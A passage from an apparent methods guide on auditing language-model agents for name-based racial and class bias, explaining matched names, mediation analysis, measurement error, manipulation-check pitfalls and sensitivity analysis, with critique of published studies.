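In the full table, the three-point gap follows the income of the postcode rather than its region. An auditor who compared only the higher-income postcode in Massachusetts with the lower-income one in Alabama would find the same gap and might call it regional bias. Even with the full table, the auditor should check what region, income and ethnicity the agent infers from each postcode, because the agent may not recognise some postcodes and the neighbourhoods may differ in ethnic make-up as well as income.

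*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) used a similar comparison for academic text that a model wrote in the role of British or Chinese scholars. The researchers checked whether the scholar's academic role, or an English-medium or Chinese-medium setting, could explain the differences between nationalities, and concluded that neither did. But the differences weren't significant in the English-medium setting, and in the Chinese-medium setting they depended largely on a small group of British postdocs. The model was playing these scholars rather than interacting with them, so the study is only indirect evidence of how a model perceives a counterpart's nationality.

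Another method is to tell a story in which chance determines the attribute. In one version of the survey on nuclear weapons, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived and the country remained a democracy, or died and the military took over. Most differences in the placebo answers became much smaller, because the outcome of a shooting reveals little about a country's wealth or religion. A buyer could similarly mention that her employer assigned new staff by lottery to its offices in Alabama and Massachusetts. This varies where she lives now, but not where she grew up, which may matter more to the agent. The method doesn't extend to race, since Dafoe and his co-authors found it hard to imagine a process that assigns race at random.

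### Choosing names that match on class

The easiest way to control for perceived class is to state it in the prompt, but this may not be enough. In the fifth survey by Crabtree and colleagues, 1,858 people read that a named person had a high-school degree, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. This gap was much smaller, but still present, for Ivy League graduates.

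Even when a description states one fact, a cue can also change what readers infer about others. Dafoe and his co-authors described a welfare applicant named Emily or Latoya and, in one version, added an assessment of her quality as a worker. The assessment reduced most of the differences between what readers inferred about Emily and about Latoya, but they still made different guesses about whether she had grown up poor and would have another child soon. A stated fact can even make a difference larger. If respondents to the survey on nuclear weapons are told that the country is in the Middle East, calling it a democracy should change their beliefs about its religion more than if they are not told the region, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than in the world as a whole.

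The auditor can instead look for names that differ in perceived race but match on perceived class. Landgrave and Weller's ratings of eight names illustrate this. The last column is the average class rating, with the four classes scored from 1 (working) to 4 (upper).

| Name | Race as intended | Working | Lower middle | Middle | Upper | Average class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Smith | 86% | 17% | 5% | 65% | 14% | 2.75 |
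| Ethan Miller | 91% | 12% | 6% | 51% | 32% | 3.03 |
| John Ryan | 93% | 16% | 10% | 61% | 12% | 2.69 |
| Daniel Schmitz | 90% | 16% | 10% | 47% | 26% | 2.84 |
| Tyreke Brown | 85% | 20% | 28% | 46% | 6% | 2.38 |
| Jamal Gaines | 85% | 45% | 14% | 35% | 6% | 2.03 |
| DeMar Washington | 93% | 29% | 21% | 43% | 7% | 2.28 |
| Kobe Jefferson | 82% | 22% | 18% | 49% | 10% | 2.48 |

To match names on perceived class, the auditor needs to compare all four class categories. Raters called Nicholas Smith and Tyreke Brown "working class" at similar rates, 17% and 20%, but they called Tyreke Brown lower middle class far more often. By average class, the closest pair is John Ryan and Kobe Jefferson, who differ by 0.21. The averages for the four white and four Black names differ by 0.53.

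With so few ratings per name, the true difference between John Ryan and Kobe Jefferson could be anything from about zero to 0.5. Picking the closest of many pairs also favours pairs that look close by chance. An auditor studying a model can solve both problems by collecting many more ratings and then having the chosen pairs rated again in fresh runs. The ratings should come from the audited model itself.

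Matching names on class can also weaken the cue for race. The name Kobe Jefferson is the closest match on class, but raters identified it as Black less often than any of the other three Black names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a similar finding by Gaddis that, within a racial group, the names highly educated mothers commonly give their children convey race less strongly.

A smaller gap between matched names therefore doesn't prove that class explained the original gap. Suppose matched names reduce the gap from three points to two, while the difference in how often the agent perceives the buyer as Black falls from 61 to 40 percentage points. If perceived race were the only cause and its effect were proportional, the gap would fall to $3 \times 40/61$, or about two points. The weaker cue for race could then account for the whole reduction.

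### When class is part of the effect of race

A person may discriminate against Black people because they associate them with poverty, but matching treats class as a separate attribute that happens to come with the name. Crabtree et al. write that some researchers may regard names that signal both race and class as a "feature, not a bug". On this view, controlling for perceived class removes part of the discrimination the audit was meant to detect.

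The same could be true of agent B. If it infers from the name that Lakisha is Black, and from her race that she probably has a low income, then perceived race causes her smaller discount through perceived income. If it associates the name directly with low income, perceived race doesn't affect the discount. Matching on income would eliminate the gap in both cases. Crabtree and his co-authors point out that we can interpret a matched comparison as the full effect of race only if we assume that perceived race doesn't affect perceived class.

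An auditor can test this assumption by stating the buyer's race instead of giving her name, then asking the agent about her income. If the agent expects a lower income when the prompt says that the buyer is Black, race alone can change its view of income. This doesn't prove that the agent inferred income from race when it saw the name Lakisha.

The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know. Matched names test whether the agent would treat Black and white buyers differently if it thought they were equally well off. A developer trying to correct the agent needs to know this, because an instruction to ignore race may not help if the agent is responding to income. A regulator who wants to know whether buyers with typically Black names pay more should leave the names unmatched, because those buyers get the smaller discount whether the agent is responding to race or to income.

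## Attributing a disparity to a perceived attribute: mediation analysis

A disparity can have several causes. The selling agent may give Lakisha a smaller discount partly because it takes her to be poor and partly because of something else it associates with her name. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the disparity arises through a given mediator, such as the perception that she is poor. The calculation needs only the name, the perception and the discount from each run, and takes seconds. The estimate is meaningful only if certain assumptions hold about what caused the differences in perception, and an auditor can easily violate these without noticing.

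### Splitting the disparity

In another invented version of the laptop audit, discounts are in dollars and perceived income is the mediator. Each buyer has a name from list A or list B. The agent perceives 20% of buyers with A names and 70% of buyers with B names as low-income. It starts with a discount of $100, subtracts $4 if the buyer has a B name, and subtracts $20 if it perceives the buyer as low-income. Buyers with A names therefore get an average discount of $96 and buyers with B names get $82, a disparity of $14.

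The $14 disparity can be split by changing one thing at a time. Buyers with A names get an average discount of $96. If they kept their names but the agent perceived their incomes as it would have under B names, it would take 70% of them to be low-income, and their average discount would fall to $86. Changing the names too would lower it to $82. The first drop, $10, is the indirect effect, and the second, $4, is the direct effect. Perceived income therefore accounts for 71% of the disparity.

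In symbols, $M(A)$ is the perception that the agent would form of a buyer with an A name, and $M(B)$ is the one it would form with a B name. $Y(A, M(B))$ is the discount it would give under an A name if it perceived the buyer as it would have under a B name. With $E$ for the average over all runs, the three quantities are:

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(A, M(A)) - Y(B, M(B))] = 14$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = E[Y(A, M(A)) - Y(A, M(B))] = 10$$

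$$\text{natural direct effect} = E[Y(A, M(B)) - Y(B, M(B))] = 4$$

Apart from the sign, these definitions match those in Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), which credits the terms to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The effects are called "natural" because the perception takes the value it would have taken on its own under one of the names. For a controlled direct effect, the perception is instead held at the same value for every buyer. The $4 direct effect may still run through perceived race, the agent's familiarity with the name, or anything else that B names convey.

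The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose the agent takes off $20 for perceived low income if the buyer has a B name, but only $10 if the buyer has an A name. The average is then $98 for A names and $82 for B names. Changing the perception first gives an indirect effect of $5 and a direct effect of $11. Changing the name first gives an indirect effect of $10 and a direct effect of $6. Perceived income accounts for either 31% or 63% of the same disparity, so the auditor should report both figures.

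No ordinary run produces $Y(A, M(B))$, because an agent that sees an A name forms the perception that goes with that name. In mediation analysis, the auditor changes only the name and tries to infer $Y(A, M(B))$ from those runs. Imai et al. note that some statisticians are uneasy about estimating something that nobody can observe. An auditor who can change the agent's perception directly may get closer to observing it.

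### The regression version

Let $Z$ be 1 for a B name and 0 for an A name, and let $M$ be 1 if the agent perceives the buyer as low-income. The auditor fits two equations:

$$M = a_1 + \beta Z + e_1$$

$$Y = a_2 + \theta Z + \gamma M + e_2$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the name on the perception, $\gamma$ is the effect of the perception on the discount among buyers with the same kind of name, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are what the equations leave unexplained. The direct effect is $\theta$ and the indirect effect is $\beta\gamma$. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is −20 and $\theta$ is −4, so the indirect effect is −10. Negative direct and indirect effects mean that buyers with B names get smaller discounts.

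A 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny made this product method popular. Epidemiologists more often use a difference method. They regress the outcome on the cue alone, which gives −14 here, then add the mediator, which gives −4, and count the change as the indirect effect. VanderWeele (2016) explains in *Mediation Analysis* that the two methods always agree for ordinary linear regression. They can disagree when the analyst uses logistic regression for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. If more than about 10% of the answers are yes, neither method is valid, and the difference method tends to understate the indirect effect. For such cases, VanderWeele recommends a log-binomial model, which compares probabilities instead of odds. If the perception matters more for one set of names than for the other, the second equation also needs a term for $Z$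 times $M$.

Baron and Kenny told researchers to confirm a total effect before looking for a mediator. Imai and colleagues show that this step is unnecessary, because the direct and indirect effects can cancel out. If the agent cut the discount by $20 for perceived low income but added $10 for a B name, both groups would average $96. An audit of discounts alone would show no disparity, even though the agent penalises every buyer it perceives as poor.

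### Why randomising the name is not enough

Imai and his co-authors call their main assumption sequential ignorability. The first half is that the name a run gets is unrelated to the discounts and perceptions the run would produce under either name. Randomising the names ensures this. The second half is that, among runs with the same name and the same recorded background features, which buyers the agent perceives as low-income is as good as random. The auditor didn't randomise these perceptions. Something made the agent perceive one B-name buyer as low-income and another not, and if the same thing also affects the discount, $\gamma$ will be wrong.

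The error can be large enough to reverse the sign. VanderWeele describes a randomised trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression. Patients who got the therapy also took more antidepressants, which could have explained the benefit. But in a standard mediation analysis, antidepressants appeared to make depression worse. The trial had randomised only the therapy, and the likely reason for this result is that patients in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement, were more likely to take the drugs.

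In an audit, the wording of the prompt can play the part of the bereavement. Suppose that the agent ignores both names and perceived income when it sets the discount. It offers $100, or $80 if the buyer asks about paying in instalments, and half of the buyers ask, whatever their names. The question also makes the agent more likely to perceive the buyer as low-income:

| Buyer's name | Perceived as low-income, no question about instalments | Perceived as low-income, question about instalments | Average discount |
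|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 36% | $90 |
| B | 50% | 90% | $90 |

The agent again perceives 20% of A-name buyers and 70% of B-name buyers as low-income, but the two groups get the same average discount. Buyers who ask about instalments get smaller discounts. Among A-name buyers, 90% of those perceived as low-income asked, against 40% of the others, so their average discounts are $82 and $92 respectively. Mediation analysis treats this $10 difference as the effect of the perception and multiplies it by 0.5, the difference between 70% and 20%. This produces two spurious effects, with perceived income lowering B-name buyers' average discount by $5 and something else about their names raising it by $5.

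An auditor who recorded which buyers asked about instalments can compare buyers who did the same and find that the perception makes no difference. This works because the name didn't influence whether the buyer asked, but in a live negotiation it might. If a second model plays the buyer, and the selling agent opens more coolly with B names, the buyer may ask about instalments more often. The question is then a consequence of the name and a cause of both the perception and the discount. Sequential ignorability assumes there is no such variable, and adding the question to the regression doesn't fix the analysis. The auditor can avoid the problem by scripting the buyer's messages in advance. VanderWeele's more general advice is to leave little time between the cause and the mediator, which here means measuring the perception soon after the agent reads the name.

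Scripting doesn't help with the agent's other perceptions. A name can change perceived race and perceived income together, as it did for the people whom Crabtree and colleagues surveyed. Suppose the agent gives $20 less to buyers it perceives as Black and ignores income, but tends to perceive Black buyers as low-income too. Within each list of names, the buyers it perceives as low-income will then get less on average, and an analysis with perceived income as the only mediator will attribute some of the effect of perceived race to income. A regression that includes both perceptions can in principle separate their effects, but only if the agent sometimes perceives a buyer as white and poor or as Black and rich. When the two perceptions nearly always go together, it is safer to estimate how much of the disparity runs through them jointly.

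### Reports that are wrong some of the time

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows what the agent perceived. In the discount example, perceived income actually accounts for $10 of the $14. Suppose the agent misreports one in ten of the buyers it perceives as low-income as "not low-income", and one in ten of the buyers it perceives as not low-income as "low-income".

The reports now put 26% of A-name buyers and 66% of B-name buyers in the low-income group, so the difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to 40. The apparent effect of the perception also shrinks, because each reported group contains some buyers who belong in the other. Of the A-name buyers reported as low-income, the agent perceived only 69% that way, because it perceived just 20% of all A-name buyers as low-income and the reports mislabel some of the other 80%. A-name buyers reported as low-income receive an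 average discount of $86.15, while those reported as not low-income receive $99.46, a difference of about $13.30 instead of $20.

Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of $0.40 \times 13.3$, or about $5.3. An error rate of 10% has cut the indirect effect almost in half, from 71% of the disparity to 38%, and the other $4.7 is counted in the direct effect instead. Using the discounts of B-name buyers instead gives about $6.0. The difference between the two estimates is also an artefact, because the perception costs $20 under either kind of name.

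Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, summarise earlier work showing that errors in measuring the mediator, when unrelated to the cue and the outcome, understate the indirect effect and overstate the direct effect. Blakely, McKenzie and Carter (2013), in *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects*, simulated health data in which the mediator truly accounted for 52% of an association. When the measurement was wrong 30% of the time in both directions, the mediator appeared to account for 9%. At the same error rate, the $10 in the discount example would shrink to about $1.10. Errors in recording the cause did much less damage to the percentage, but an audit's errors are all in measuring the mediator, because the auditor knows exactly which name the agent saw.

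If errors in the agent's reports are equally common for both kinds of name and don't depend on the discount, they make the indirect effect look too small. An indirect effect that still looks large then presumably means that the perception matters. But reports often don't meet these conditions. Suppose that the agent reports its perceptions of A-name buyers accurately but, when asked about B-name buyers, falls back on a stereotype and calls 95% of them low-income. The names now seem to change the perception by 75 percentage points. Calculated from the A-name discounts, the indirect effect is $15, which is more than the whole disparity. The auditor would conclude that the agent slightly favours B names once perceived income is accounted for.

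An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them with simple algebra. With 10% errors in both directions, the true difference in perception is $0.40/0.80 = 0.50$, and a similar calculation recovers the $20. Statisticians usually estimate error rates from a sample in which they know the truth. The closest equivalent in an audit is a set of runs in which the prompt states the buyer's income, though the agent may report a stated income more reliably than an inferred one.

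Hochstedler Webb and Wells developed methods that need no such sample. They require a measurement that is better than chance and a recorded variable related to how often it errs. The wording of the question could be that variable, since an auditor can randomise it in the copy of the negotiation without affecting the discount in the original. The methods also assume that the statistical model of the error includes everything the error depends on, so a stereotype that affects only reports about B names would have to be included.

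### Dropping the runs that fail the check

Discarding the runs in which the cue didn't work can inflate the disparity. In the discount example, the auditor would keep only the A-name buyers whom the agent didn't perceive as low-income and the B-name buyers whom it did. The first group gets $100 and the second gets $76, so the disparity rises from $14 to $24.

Saying that B names cost buyers $24 overstates the harm by 71%. The $24 adds the full $20 penalty for perceived low income to the $4 for the name, which would be the disparity if every B-name buyer and no A-name buyer paid the penalty. Instead, 20% of A-name buyers and 70% of B-name buyers pay it.

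Dropping runs can also create a disparity where there was none. In the example with instalments, the agent gives both groups $90 on average. Among buyers who pass the check, 40% of those with A-names and 64% of those with B-names asked about instalments. In the remaining runs, the averages are about $92 for A-names and $87 for B-names. Randomisation had made the two groups alike, but they now differ because the check kept different kinds of run from each.

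Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people for failing a manipulation check. They prove that this can bias the result even if equal numbers fail in every group, since different kinds of people may fail under different conditions. They then repeated a survey about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons lab that had originally dropped everyone who failed. Respondents read that conventional weapons would be as effective as nuclear ones, somewhat less effective or much less effective. Many of those who failed had read "somewhat less effective" and taken it to mean "much less effective". With them included, support for a nuclear strike was practically the same in those two conditions. The original survey had therefore understated how readily people would support a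 strike, whereas the filter in the discount example overstates the disparity.

The mistake is common even among professional experimenters. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% had dropped cases or adjusted their results using a variable measured after the treatment, which the treatment could have changed. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. A mediation analysis also adjusts for a variable measured after the treatment, since $M$ is in the second equation. The second half of sequential ignorability justifies this adjustment, and an auditor who doesn't believe it has no more reason to trust $\theta$ than the filtered $24.

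The disparity over all runs should therefore remain the main result. Screening names before the audit, as Wei et al. did for the Trust Game, is safe because it doesn't unbalance the comparison. Dividing the disparity by the change in perception is riskier, as Aronow et al. caution. In the discount example, it gives $14/0.5 = 28$ dollars instead of 20 because it also attributes the direct effect of 4 dollars to perception.

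### When the perception does not vary

A mediation analysis compares buyers whom the agent perceives differently although their names come from the same list. If the list fully determines the perception, there are no such buyers. Suppose the agent perceives every B-name buyer as low-income and no A-name buyer as low-income. $Z$ and $M$ are then the same column of zeros and ones, and a penalty of $14 for the name and nothing for the perception fits the data exactly as well as the reverse or any split between the two. Sequential ignorability rules out this case by requiring each value of the mediator to occur under each version of the cue.

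Names that all four models in *AgentFairBench* read as intended every time are thus ideal for a manipulation check but useless for this kind of analysis, at least if the auditor records race as a single category. Names that are almost always read as intended are little better. If the model labels 98% of 1,000 B-name buyers as low-income, the estimate for B names depends on the other 20 runs. If discounts have a standard deviation of $15, the average for those 20 has a standard error of more than $3. Those runs may also be unusual, since such a strong cue failed in them.

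Running the same prompt thousands of times doesn't solve this, because the agent's answers can vary even when its perception doesn't. Each time the agent reads an identical prompt, its activations are the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. The randomness enters when it picks its words. Suppose it always puts the chance that a buyer is low-income at 20% for A names and 70% for B names, and takes off $20 times that chance, plus the $4 for a B name. The average prices are $96 and $82, as before. When asked about the buyer's income in a separate copy of the prompt, the agent answers "low-income" in 20% of runs for A names and 70% for B names.

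The mediation analysis fails even though the reports match the agent's perceptions perfectly on average. Because the reports come from a separate copy, they have no link to the discount that a regression could use. Every B-name buyer gets $82, whether the copy answered "low-income" or not. The analysis therefore finds no effect of perception and assigns the whole $14 to the direct effect, although $10 of it runs through perceived income.

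Repeated sampling can vary the perception only if the agent writes out its reasoning before it names a price. It may write in one run that the buyer is probably short of money and in another that she isn't, and the rest of each run then builds on what it wrote. The auditor can use this variation, though the written reasoning may leave out other things that moved the price.

### Comparing people who read the same name differently

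The variation can also come from the readers. Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, recruited 1,500 people in the United States to act as employers. The job candidates were real workers who had transcribed financial receipts, and the participants saw only their first names. People mostly associate ten of the 30 names with white workers and ten with Black workers, and the other ten are ambiguous. Each participant first estimated, for six of the names, how many out of ten people with that name are Black, white and so on. They also gave their impressions of the workers' age, education, productivity and character. They then made ten choices between two names, earning a small bonus each time they picked the more productive worker.

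Across more than 14,000 choices, participants were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire a worker they were sure was Black than one they were sure was white. Controlling for their beliefs about the worker's age, education, productivity and character reduced the gap to 13.1 points. Those beliefs explain the 16.5-point reduction only if nothing else affected both the beliefs and the choices. Even then, the figure wouldn't show whether participants inferred low productivity from race or from the name itself.

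Abel and Burger's more useful comparison is between participants who were given the same two names but perceived their race differently. Whatever the names convey to everyone, such as being rare or old-fashioned, is the same for all of these participants, so it can't explain the gap between them, which was still about 16 points. With the same approach, the difference in expected productivity between Black and white workers fell from 25% to 15%, and to 12% when the other beliefs were included. So a large part of the penalty varies with how a person perceives a name, beyond what the name conveys to people in general.

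Perceived race wasn't randomised, so the comparison can't remove all confounding. Someone who perceives a woman named Krystal as Black may also perceive her as poorer than other participants do. Participants who read more names as Black might also differ in their attitudes, although the gap hardly changed when Abel and Burger compared each participant's choices only with that person's other choices.

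They also show that a crude measure of perceived race can hide its effect. Participants thought on average that 77% of Colins are white and 60% of Roberts are, but around 90% of them would have named white as the most likely race for either. If each name gets a single category, the regression can't attribute the preference for Colin to race. In simulations, regressions using single categories missed about half of the racial penalty. An auditor should therefore record how strongly the agent associates a buyer with a race, by asking for a number out of ten or using a calibrated probe. The finer scale also captures some variation among names that the agent always puts in the same category. Measurement error is still a problem on a continuous scale, though, and Valeri, Lin and VanderWeele (2014), in *Mediation analysis when a continuous mediator is measured with error*, warn that it can severely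 undermine a mediation analysis.

### The equivalent for a model

A single model is more like one participant than like 1,500, so the most literal translation of Abel and Burger's comparison would use many models. Morla and her co-authors' raters disagreed widely about the status of the same Black-coded names, so there is some variation to work with. The test would be whether a model that reads a particular name as poorer than other models do, and poorer than it reads most names, also treats that name worse than they do. This comparison removes both what a name conveys to every model and how generous each model is overall. But it would need many models that don't all share the same habits, and the result would describe models in general, whereas the retailer wants to know about its own selling agent.

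For one model, the auditor can create several versions of the negotiation and run each under both names, with the same messages from the buyer. For each version, the auditor measures how much the B name raises the perceived chance of low income and how much it lowers the discount, averaged over many runs. If perceived income affects the discount, the disparity should be larger in versions where the name changes perceived income more. By the rule in the discount example, the disparity is $8 when the chance rises by 20 points and $20 when it rises by 80 points. A line through these points has a slope of $20 per 100 points, which is the effect of the perception, and an intercept of $4, which is the direct effect.

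This comparison avoids the problem with instalments. The question changed both the perception and the discount, but each negotiation included it under both names or neither, so the disparity is zero either way and the line is flat. The comparison also works with perceptions that are fixed for a given prompt, because it doesn't use the random variation between identical runs.

This method has its own weaknesses. Negotiations in which a B name strongly suggests low income may also be the ones in which it strongly suggests race, for example because the buyer's other messages give no evidence of either. The auditor can measure both changes in perception and include them in the same regression, but this requires negotiations in which the two don't rise and fall together. Perceived income may also affect the agent's behavior more in some negotiations than in others, perhaps because the laptop is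 expensive. If those are the negotiations in which the name most strongly suggests income, the regression line will be too steep.

### Sensitivity analysis

No amount of data from the runs can confirm sequential ignorability. An auditor can still work out how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Imai and his co-authors use the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two regression equations:

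$$\rho = \text{Corr}(e_1, e_2)$$

If nothing but the name affects both the perception and the discount, $\rho$ is zero. It is negative if a hidden factor makes the agent perceive more buyers as low-income and also lowers their discounts. The auditor recalculates the indirect effect for a range of values of $\rho$ and finds the value at which the effect is zero.

Suppose that in the discount example, other features of the negotiation make discounts vary by a standard deviation of $15. The indirect effect of $10 then disappears when $\rho$ reaches about −0.5. Imai and colleagues also express such values as shares of variation. A single hidden factor could produce this correlation if it explained about half of the variation in the perception that the name doesn't explain, and about half of the variation in the discount that the name and the perception don't explain. The auditor can then ask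 whether any feature of the negotiations is likely to matter that much, as a strong one such as the question about instalments might.

In their example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report were less tolerant of the Klan, and nearly all of that difference seemed to arise because the report changed how much importance they gave to public order. This indirect effect keeps its sign unless $\rho$ is below −0.68, but it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once $\rho$ falls to about −0.49. The most obvious hidden factor was political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to be more sympathetic to the Klan, which would make $\rho$ positive. Correcting for it would have strengthened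 the finding. An auditor should likewise ask whether correcting for a suspected factor would strengthen or weaken the finding before considering the factor's size.

The method covers only hidden factors that existed before the cue, so it misses anything the name itself causes, such as a second perception that also lowers the discount. Such effects are the more serious threat in most audits of names, and a reassuring value of $\rho$ gives no information about them.

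Errors in the reports call for the same treatment. Here the auditor has observed that the agent reports 26% of A-name buyers and 66% of B-name buyers as low-income, with average discounts of $86.15 and $99.46 for the two groups of A-name buyers. The estimate depends on how often the auditor assumes the reports are wrong:

| Assumed error rate in both directions | Indirect effect | Share of the $14 disparity |
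|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.30 | 38% |
| 5% | $7.10 | 50% |
| 10% | $10.00 | 71% |
| 15% | $15.80 | 113% |

For the same runs, varying the assumed error rate over a range of only 15 percentage points changes the estimated role of perceived income from minor to larger than the disparity itself. An auditor who can't narrow that range should publish the whole table instead of a single row.

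## Studies that compare a model's inference with its decisions

If an audit records both what a model infers about its counterparts and how it treats them, the auditor can check whether the two are correlated. Tonneau and colleagues did this with the 14.8 million prompts they used to compare names, dialect and other cues.

The researchers started with 14,440 requests for advice, chosen so that the right answer doesn't depend on race. Users described symptoms and asked whether to seek care, described a job offer and asked what starting salary to request, or described a situation such as unpaid overtime and asked whether it was illegal. The researchers signalled race in four ways. Some prompts began with a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone, some with a note stating the user's race, and some with a real conversation that a Black or white American had held with a chatbot. For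 the fourth method, GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American English, and a native speaker checked the translations. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 gave the advice.

Whether a model seemed to favour Black or white users often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. To find out why, Tonneau and his co-authors asked the same models to classify the user in each prompt as Black, white or unknown, though GPT-5.2 classified only a sample of the prompts.

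### Which cues the models read as Black

The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue signalled a Black user, averaged over the three tasks.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

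The choice of names made a large difference. GPT-5.2's figure was 35.6% for a list with names such as Jamarcus and Lakendra, and 8.6% for one that also includes Jackson, Naomi and Natasha. Even the higher figure is far below the 100% that Morla and her co-authors found for names shown alone. Their study also used different models and names, so the surrounding request may explain only part of the gap.

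When the prompt contained no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 nearly always answered "white", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". A default of "white" makes a model look accurate on white names. Llama 3.1 classified 98% of the white names on one list correctly, but it also answered "white" for about 94% of the Black names. It answered "Black" for 4.9% of the Black names and just under 2% of the white ones, so the rate of "Black" answers was only about three percentage points higher for Black names.

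The wording of the question may have encouraged this default to "white". The models had to guess even when the signals were weak, and could answer "unknown" only if there was no meaningful signal. If they couldn't decide between Black and white, they had to pick the more plausible option given language patterns in the US population. Most Americans are white, so a model could follow these instructions and answer "white" to every weak cue. But GPT-5.2 got the same instructions and still preferred "unknown", so the wording doesn't fully explain the default.

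### The regression

For each model and task, Tonneau and his co-authors fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$Y_{pc} = \alpha_p + \gamma M_{pc} + \theta Z_{pc} + \phi G_{pc} + e_{pc}$$

Here $Y_{pc}$ is the model's answer to request $p$ with cue $c$. $M_{pc}$ is 1 if the model classified the user as Black and 0 if white. $Z_{pc}$ is 1 if the cue signalled a Black user and 0 if a white one. $G_{pc}$ is the prompt's Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade a reader needs. The full version has extra terms for "unknown" and for prompts without a racial cue.

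The constant $\alpha_p$ is a prompt fixed effect, so each request has its own constant. It absorbs differences between requests, such as surgeons earning more than cashiers, so the other coefficients come from comparing answers to the same request under different cues. The regression includes the reading grade because cues also change how a prompt is written. Earlier conversations raised the grade by about five, and African American English lowered it by 0.65.

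The table gives the results in percentage points for the yes-or-no tasks and in dollars for salaries.

| Model and task | Classified as Black, not white | Cue for Black, not white | One reading grade higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, health | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2, health | −0.8 | +0.03 | +0.4 |
| OLMo 2, legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
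| OLMo 2, salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2, health | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading grade is significant in all nine rows, and inferred race is significant in all except those for GPT-5.2's health and legal advice. For the same request, Llama 3.1 advised users it classified as Black to seek care 5 percentage points more often than users it classified as white. A prompt five grades harder to read would more than cancel that difference. Apart from the fixed effects, these variables explain less than 5% of the variation in Llama 3.1's health advice and about 0.1% of the variation in its salary advice.

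### Does the advice follow the inference?

Tonneau and his co-authors conclude that the advice follows inferred race more closely than signalled race, but in GPT-5.2's health and legal advice only signalled race has a significant effect. This is easy to miss because the paper's summary table omits significance stars for signalled race. The full results in the appendix show that it is significant in all nine rows. For example, the $238 effect for GPT-5.2 has a standard error of $43.

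The count of seven significant coefficients for inferred race is less certain than it appears. The researchers ran a second set of regressions to test other measures of wording. Its starting coefficients are nearly the same, but the researchers marked only three of the nine as significant, and GPT-5.2's $1,239 isn't one of them. The second set may use standard errors that account for repeated requests, since each request appears about a thousand times in the data for the two open models.

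A more serious problem is that none of the main regressions controls for the type of cue. Each request came with 11 different statements that the user was Black and with 300 Black names. Based on counts like these and the rates in the first table, explicit statements produced nearly all of OLMo 2's correct "Black" answers and about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's. For Llama 3.1, they produced about a third, and names produced about 60%. For OLMo 2, "classified as Black" therefore means little more than that the prompt said the user was Black.

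This can mislead. Suppose that any note stating the user's race, Black or white, raises the recommended salary by $1,000, and that names have no effect. If the model answers "Black" only when a note states that the user is Black, then every prompt it classifies as Black contains a note about race, but only about 1% of the prompts it classifies as white do. The regression would attribute nearly all of the $1,000 to inferred race, even though the model treats Black and white users identically.

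The extra measures of wording, such as length and politeness, don't help here because prompts with names and prompts with explicit statements average 48 and 49 words and are almost identical on the other measures. The results also change with the choice of controls. OLMo 2's coefficient on inferred race for legal advice is −1.7 points without the reading grade as a control and +4.8 with it.

One regression in the appendix holds the type of cue constant by using only the prompts in dialect. Llama 3.1 recommended $11,057 less to users it classified as Black in this regression, but $427 more in the main one. However, each request has only one dialect version, so this regression can't include prompt fixed effects and compares users who asked about different jobs. Llama 3.1 may have classified more users as Black when the job was badly paid.

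A better test would keep the fixed effects and compare names only with other names. GPT-5.2 classified about a third of the users with names from one list as Black, which leaves enough variation to test whether it gave those users different advice. The names of those users might still differ from the others in the social class they suggest.

### Why the coefficient is not an indirect effect

The indirect effect is $\gamma$ times the change in perception, so even a correct $\gamma$ is not enough to calculate it. The change in perception varied widely between cues. For Llama 3.1, the list of names that changed its perception of race by about three points would have an indirect effect on salary of about $0.03 \times 427$, or $13, while an explicit statement would have an effect of about $424. An auditor therefore has to calculate the indirect effect separately for each cue.

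Both figures are also valid only under sequential ignorability, and misclassification distorts them. The classifications came from separate requests that presented the prompt as text to annotate, so the model may have made the inference only because it was asked.

### OLMo 2 and dialect

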